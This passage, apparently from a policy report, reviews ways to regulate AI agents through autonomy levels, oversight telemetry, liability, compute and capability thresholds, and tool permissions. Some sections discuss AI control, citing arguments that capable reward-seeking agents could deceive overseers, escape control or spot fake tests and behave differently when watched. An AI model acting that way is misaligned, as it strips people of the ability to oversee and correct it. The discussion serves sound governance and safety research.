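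Many of the grades depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, for example, the "human input mode" setting has three values. "Always" makes the agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it run until somebody tells it to stop, and "never" means it doesn't wait for anyone. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a sealed container or directly on the user's machine.

Three researchers graded ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept logs or offered a better way to see what the agents were doing. The graders' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in the framework's settings.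 The poor agreement about actions is a problem for regulators, who will often care most about what an agent can do.

The method is inexpensive and carries no risk of an accident during testing. It also works before release, although it requires access to the code. But the setting can be misleading, because even an agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click. Their three grades cannot capture this difference. Ten applications are also too few to show how agents in general are set up.

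### Watching agents in use

Telemetry, the usage records that software collects automatically, shows what people do with those settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers built on its models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

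Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Time is a crude measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and would appear less autonomous.

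The supervision data are more informative. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks that need more input.

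Among customers' own agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because spot checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also can't link these calls into sessions or see any review that a customer carries out later.

A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about five actions in a typical novice's session and twelve in an expert's,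 so by this measure the same product is more than twice as autonomous when an expert uses it. The study excluded sessions in which Claude Code ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of its use and are presumably the most autonomous.

A regulator can therefore inspect an agent's code before release to learn what its settings permit. Telemetry shows how people use that freedom, but only the company that runs the service has it. These studies cover a single company and mostly software work, where people can check results by running the code.

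### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* based on their levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government body, non-profit or company could issue it. To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent will not exceed the stated level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

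Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, testers rate it level 5. If not, a human or another AI system helps in later rounds, first with approvals, then with advice, then more actively, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

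This procedure is flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, and an agent can need help without asking for it. An agent that spends money badly without supervision would fail the first round and get a lower autonomy rating than a competent agent with the same freedom. The rating would therefore depend partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A better certification test would count the consequential actions an agent takes without asking, whether or not they turn out well.

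A certificate partly answers the objection that agents change level from task to task. It sets a maximum level, so an agent can consult its user closely on one task and hardly at all on the next without breaching it. But users, as well as developers, change the level. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about command-line instructions. A level 4 certificate would mean little for such a product unless the software prevented users from turning off approvals.

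### Liability that follows control

Another proposal, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) from the European think tank Interface, uses the level of autonomy to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. It takes UK law on automated vehicles as its model. By Interface's account, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" from criminal liability for how a car drives in self-driving mode and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. Civil claims fall under a 2018 Act, which requires the insurer to compensate the victim promptly. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

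Interface suggests five levels for agents on the same principle. The user would remain largely liable at levels 1 and 2, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision. Responsibility would begin to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they would bear most of it at level 5. However, the same brief elsewhere groups level 3 with the levels at which the user is still in charge, so even the scheme's proponents have not settled where responsibility begins to shift. Interface expects the scheme to encourage better controls, since a developer could reduce its liability by adding approval steps for financial transactions.

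The comparison with cars has weaknesses, some of which Interface admits. A regulator has to authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but no authority does this for agents. Cars also work in a more limited domain. When Interface published its brief, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the law worked even for them. Interface warns that people might use highly autonomous agents carelessly if they knew that someone else would pay, so it wants users to keep a duty to choose and oversee them carefully.

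Agents' switching between levels of autonomy is a greater problem here than it is for certificates. A car enters self-driving mode at a definite moment, but an agent may choose a flight by itself, ask the user about the hotel and then pay without asking, all within a minute. A court would need to know how much control the user had at the step that caused the loss, so the scheme needs the logs of agents' decisions and handovers that Interface recommends.

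Approval steps can also shift liability without improving control. If a user who approves each action remains responsible for it, a developer can protect itself by adding an approval button that people press without reading the request. The user would then be liable for a decision that the agent had in effect made.

People don't assign blame according to five levels of autonomy either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked about 160 people in the UK and the US to read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and to rate the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user was rated 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 50 and 74. When the AI had chosen the goal as well, the ratings were almost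 the same, at 49 and 73. Blame depended on who chose the means. In a further experiment, mentioning the developer reduced the causal responsibility that people assigned to the user but not the share they assigned to the AI. These are reactions to short fictional stories and don't show who ought to pay. But they suggest that a jury would find it easier to apply a single boundary, between agents that carry out a specified act and agents that choose the act, than a five-step scale.

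### A duty to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead makes autonomy a factor in how much human oversight a high-risk system needs. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The duty depends mainly on what the system is used for, such as recruitment or law enforcement, so it doesn't matter much if an agent moves between levels of autonomy during a task. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that governments can also enforce existing laws on liability, consumer protection and computer crime to push developers towards agents that people can oversee.

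The main objection to such duties is that overseers end up approving whatever appears on the screen. Article 14 partly anticipates this by requiring overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

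There are two reasons to discount this result a little: the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But 13.6 per cent is far below anything a regulator would call effective oversight. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the gap, because even early on about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. Asking people less often would therefore not be enough to fix this.

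What people are asked to approve may matter more. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They clearly read the plans, although they may have rejected many of them over taste rather than danger. A rule could also reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo, which appeared to make up 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction between a coding agent whose changes a colleague can reverse and an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

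Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval of every action, and says they should ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. As a company that sells agents, it benefits from lighter rules, but its evidence against universal approval is good. Its evidence for the alternative is weaker. Experienced users interrupt more often, but people most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). This shows that they were paying attention to the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous action in time.

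A regulator could find out whether human oversight works by testing the overseers. Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens. A deployer could insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real ones and report how many its staff stopped. A rule requiring a certain catch rate would be harder to satisfy with a meaningless button than a rule requiring a human in the loop, and it would apply equally to approval, monitoring or an automated check backed by a person.

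### A ban at the top of the scale

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building agents with the highest level of autonomy. All four work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. They collected statements about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including safety, privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. Some benefits grew with autonomy, such as the amount of help an agent can give, but so did the risks to safety, privacy and security. They found no clear benefit from giving up human control completely. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and the mistake was discovered only because people compared different warning systems.

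This argument rests on plausible mechanisms and includes no measurement of how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues also see possible exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed simulation or a task so complex that human involvement makes the result worse.

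The definition is a greater difficulty for a lawmaker. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Without those three words, the definition would cover the eight AutoGen applications that could run arbitrary code in early 2025, whereas *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A ban based on this definition would in effect limit tools and permissions, because an agent's legality would depend on its constraints. A coding agent in a sealed container would be legal, but it would become illegal if somebody opened the container, even if the same person kept supervising it in the same way.

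A ban on agents at the top of the autonomy scale would also miss some obvious dangers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Such an agent needs only a payment tool that its developer has written, which puts it well below the top of their scale. A developer could also avoid the ban by adding an approval request that nobody reads.

Their recommendation that people have reliable ways to override an agent is easier to defend as a general rule. Even the level 5 agent that Feng and colleagues describe has an off-switch, so a law could require one without prohibiting unattended work. An off-switch would not prevent a harmful payment that takes half a second, but it would limit the damage from an agent that keeps making them.

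### Several measurements instead of one score

An agent with little autonomy can still do a great deal of harm if it has wide permissions. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Automated checks that computer systems were running properly scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. A rule triggered by an autonomy score of 6 would therefore cover the system checks but not the riskier chemical handling. The ratings are rough, however, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

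Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, replies that the problem is reducing autonomy to one number. Donnat divides it into eight functions: perception, modelling (forming a picture of the situation), planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration (managing other agents), memory, and learning. An agent may be free in some and closely controlled in others. For example, one agent might search the whole internet for investments but only draft orders for a person to send, while another works from a fixed list of shares but trades by itself. They could have the same total score, although only the second can lose money before anyone notices. Donnat also objects to a general ban on full autonomy, because it would limit every function, even those that may be safe to leave to the agent.

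Existing measurements suggest that the different aspects of autonomy should be graded separately. Claude Code's users keep most of the planning for themselves and leave most of the execution to the agent, which no single level of autonomy describes. The AutoGen application GPT-Academic always consulted a human but had the highest grade for its actions, its environment and the freedom of its component agents, and an average would have hidden both facts.

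Separate measurements also make it easier to regulate agents whose autonomy changes from task to task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the level of autonomy for each class of task, at the point where the expected harm balances the cost of human review. A travel company might let its agent change a seat without asking but require approval for a non-refundable booking. The company can do that calculation for its own losses, but it will tend to review too little when the losses fall on other people, which gives a regulator a reason to intervene.

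The drawback is complexity, since five attributes with three grades each produce 243 possible profiles, and eight functions would produce 6,561. No legislature can write a duty for each profile, but it could attach one to each measurement: a cap on the share of irreversible actions that an agent takes without approval, a minimum catch rate for the people who oversee it, and a requirement to keep fuller logs when a single instruction sets off hundreds of actions. Donnat would object that the functions interact, since an agent that can look for opportunities and create other agents to pursue them poses a different kind of risk from one that can do only one of these. Regulators could add a duty for such a combination once incident reports show that it causes harm.

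## Capability and training compute as targets

How a developer trains an agent's underlying model largely determines what the model can do, so governments worried about the most capable models looked for something to measure during training. Several chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

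### A number known before training

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

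Developers need to estimate training compute to plan and budget for a training run, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. The estimate is also available before training starts, whereas a test score requires a model to test. Training compute is hard to hide, because a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity companies have their own records.

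More compute has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship is loose. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter for models that need closer examination, but advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is more sceptical and argues that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for current thresholds to work.

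### How the EU designates a model

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Gardhouse and colleagues explain that such a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that the resulting harm could spread widely through products built on it. Nobody can establish this by inspecting a model, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

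The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and the Commission can amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

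Compute therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer of a model above the threshold has to show that it is an exception, and the Commission has to justify designating a model below it. This is a sensible way to use a weak proxy, provided that officials have time to examine smaller models. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical expertise to oversee agents effectively.

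### What the code of practice asks about agents

Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act.

The code requires developers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks that arise from the model's capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the tests must show what the model can do as part of a larger system, with tools and a scaffold. If an agent built on a model could attempt an intrusion over hundreds of steps, asking the model questions about hacking is not enough. The code also tells developers to consider whether a model could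 learn after release, and whether it could collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems.

The developer then compares its findings with risk tiers based on capability, leaving a safety margin for flaws in the tests and for later improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Although the trigger doesn't take agents into account, the resulting duties are largely about them. But these duties fall on the model's developer, which can't foresee every combination of tools, scaffold and environment. A travel company that connects a designated model to a payment card has no duties under this part of the Act, and the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses may not cover its agent either.

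### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A law could use a dangerous capability, rather than training compute, as the trigger for its requirements. Some developers already use capability triggers in their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Models at the High threshold need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical threshold also need them during development.

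To test for such a capability, evaluators can put an agent in a simulated company network and record how far it gets. Success is strong evidence that the agent has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, another tool or a larger budget might have changed the result.

Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged, partly from past trends, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

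Three months later, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it (METR, 2026). The assessment may well be accurate, but if a law depended on this kind of assessment, the company would supply most of the evidence about whether the law applied to it.

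### Measuring capability by task length

An agent's score on a hacking test is a poor guide to its ability in other areas. Task length is a more general measure. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so task length is not the time the agent spends working.

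METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable timings. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

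*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1. The agent then has an 80 per cent chance of success on a task of two and a half hours, but only a 20 per cent chance on one of 40 hours. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about six minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent figures, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any faulty ones.

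The 50 per cent figure is an average over tasks that may be very different. GPT-5's task length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows task length doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

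| Model | METR result published | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added longer tasks, but METR only has estimates of how long most of them take humans.

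ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law set its threshold at 24 hours, a model measured at 24 hours could really be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that the same tenfold increase in task length can be harder at some lengths than at others. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Task length is therefore better for tracking the pace of progress than for deciding which models a law covers.

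METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually check the result. OpenAI studied its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with extrapolations of METR's results. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that agents at Google can do tasks of only about nine minutes with 80 per cent reliability, and those at OpenAI about 16 minutes. The extrapolated times were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

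Naam derived the longer figures from a separate capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But other evidence points the same way. METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

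These results may matter less for hacking, because an attacker can tell immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, much as METR's program checks whether code runs correctly. Task length may therefore be a better guide to an agent's hacking ability than to how well it would manage a company's research.

### Goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the length of an agent's tasks, compared with the human effort they need, can serve as a proxy for goal complexity. Their scale runs from GC.0, where an agent has no goal, to GC.5, where it can generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones. AlphaGo is at GC.2 because it pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 is at GC.3, where an agent can break a goal into parts and pursue them fairly directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Waymo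 car are at GC.4, where success depends on balancing and ordering many subgoals.

Task length captures some of a goal's complexity. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them separately. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider a goal more complex if it involves trade-offs or constraints, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen. A person could book the Lisbon trip in an hour, yet the agent has to balance price, dates and comfort. A long programming task may involve fewer trade-offs.

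Goal complexity is more useful for deciding how closely to examine an agent than for deciding whether a law covers it. A tester can compare an agent's summary of a document with one that a person wrote, but has no comparable way to check a plan that trades one value against another over several years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect agents that make such plans to need more advanced methods of oversight.

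Their generality scale runs from G.0 to G.5. AlphaGo is at G.1 because it can play one game, the Waymo car is at G.2, and the two language models are at G.3 because they work across several kinds of task. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they exclude a chess program however much compute its developer uses. But they could also exclude a specialised biology model that helps people design dangerous viruses. Task length doesn't measure generality, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. METR expects the figure to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

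### What the thresholds miss

Developers and users can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold, but a new scaffold adds nothing to the compute counted toward that threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third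 of the original training compute.

Extra computing at run time has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and nobody stops it, 30 attempts give it a 96 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). The attacker gets this increase by paying to run the same model for longer. Evaluators can account for this by testing capabilities with large budgets and good scaffolds, but their results apply only to the budgets and scaffolds they tried.

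Serious incidents can also involve smaller models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware whose operators used a freely available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write commands for searching infected computers and collecting documents. By the rule of thumb above, training that model took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold. Software that required no training compute can also cause harm. In 2012 conventional trading software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, because it had permission to trade.

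Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once people have copied it, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop users from removing its safeguards. A compute threshold can still cover the developer, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. A capability trigger therefore gives regulators only a few months between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its release in an open-weight model.

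A capability test also doesn't measure what an agent is inclined to do. Two agents may be equally able to break into a bank, while only one would try it to finish an assignment. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

### Why capability still matters

The best argument for capability triggers is that an agent can't cause harm that is beyond its ability. If no version of an agent can break into a well-defended power grid, bad instructions, excessive permissions or a flaw in training won't lead to a break-in. This argument is strongest for severe harms that require rare skills. It is weak when an agent already has access to a customer's bank account, because almost any model can make a payment.

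Compute thresholds also burden few companies. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified a little over 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ operations. Training one costs tens of millions of dollars, so even an expensive evaluation adds fairly little to the total. A student who builds an agent with a small model has nothing to report. Compute thresholds limit the burden better than an autonomy threshold would, because an autonomy threshold would cover even a student's calculator agent if it ran unattended.

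Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which advanced models must be tested, but a poor basis for declaring other models safe. It will also become less useful if developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Test results can determine which safeguards a model needs, as the code of practice intends, but regulators need evaluators who can run their own tests and keep making harder ones.

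### A ban on advanced long-term planners

Some researchers think testing would fail for the most dangerous agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on long-term planning agents, especially systems that learn to maximise a reward and plan far ahead much more effectively than people. Because humans control the reward and may withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent would have a strong incentive to deceive people or remove them from control, if it had the opportunity.

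A test that gives such an agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, but a capable agent may recognise a fake opportunity and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect tests of the finished agent to be uninformative. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them, such as compute.

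The argument depends on whether advanced agents will pursue reward this single-mindedly. Current language-model agents learn first from text and then often from rewards for completing tasks, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the agents that Cohen and colleagues describe. The proposal also needs a definition of "sufficiently capable". Task length alone can't define it, because an agent that completes a week of programming might not plan better than people over years. If no test could show that a sufficiently capable agent was safe, regulators would need other evidence before they could lift the ban, such as evidence from a reliable way to inspect what a model has learned.

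### A wait before AI builds stronger AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He instead wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, measures to pace the most advanced development, and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. Under that limit, a developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

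The concern is that each model could help produce a better successor faster than people can check the results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an assessment in which METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't fully check it.

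If task length doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), a 90-day wait takes up most of one doubling, and a 14-day wait about an eighth. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and others reported that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

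Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned, in response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company might benefit from rules that stop its rivals from catching up quickly. That is a reason to let a public body set the wait and decide when it applies, but it doesn't show that a wait is useless.

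The proposal's main practical difficulty is the phrase "much stronger". A developer could avoid the wait by introducing a series of slightly stronger models, much as Japanese carmakers adjusted the weight of their cars to get easier fuel targets. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait. They would still need a measure of strength that works above the current limits of METR's tests, and access to the company's internal logs, because the restricted use happens before the public sees the model.

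## Tools, permissions and operating environment as targets

An agent's affordances are the tools, permissions, data, money and computing power that it can use. A regulator cannot infer them from training compute, because the deployer usually chooses them after the developer trains the model.

### Rules built around models

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for treating risk as a property of the model or system itself. The Act classifies systems mostly by intended use and models mostly by training compute, and both can stay the same while an agent gains new tools and permissions. Suppose a company lets its scheduling agent edit the customer database as well as the calendar. The agent can now do far more damage, but it is still a scheduling agent running on the same model, so the company's duties may not change.

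Article 25 of the Act, which the EU amended in June 2026, deals with part of this problem. A company that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then provide documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. But this rule depends on a change of purpose, and the company with the scheduling agent has changed only a permission.

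Osmond and Jego think lawmakers are mistaken to write about an agent's "reasoning" or "judgement". They want the law to address its loop, permissions and access controls instead, which an auditor can check. The UK's data protection regulator has warned that an agent might have access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego reply that this happens when a developer fails to set proper access controls, so the regulator should examine those settings. They also reject a proposal for agents that check their own plans against a treaty before acting, because a model can write a sound legal analysis and then take the forbidden action anyway.

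The paper's recommendation to regulate tools and permissions is better than its argument for doing so. An inspector can read an access list whether or not models reason. But the model still chooses among the permitted actions, so a regulator can't ignore it altogether.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy with a matrix that combines its impact with the kind of environment it works in. In a simulated environment, such as a game, the agent's effects stay inside a controlled space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on tangible objects without a person in between.

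| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor: few actions, or local and temporary effects | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial and lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An office assistant's score can rise even if its model stays the same. If it can only read and summarise a manager's email, it scores E.0 because it only observes. If the office then lets it send customers a few standard replies, the score rises to E.2 because the environment is mediated by people, the customers, who decide what to do with the messages. If it can write anything to anyone in the company's name, including promises about prices, E.3 is more appropriate because its effects are larger and last longer.

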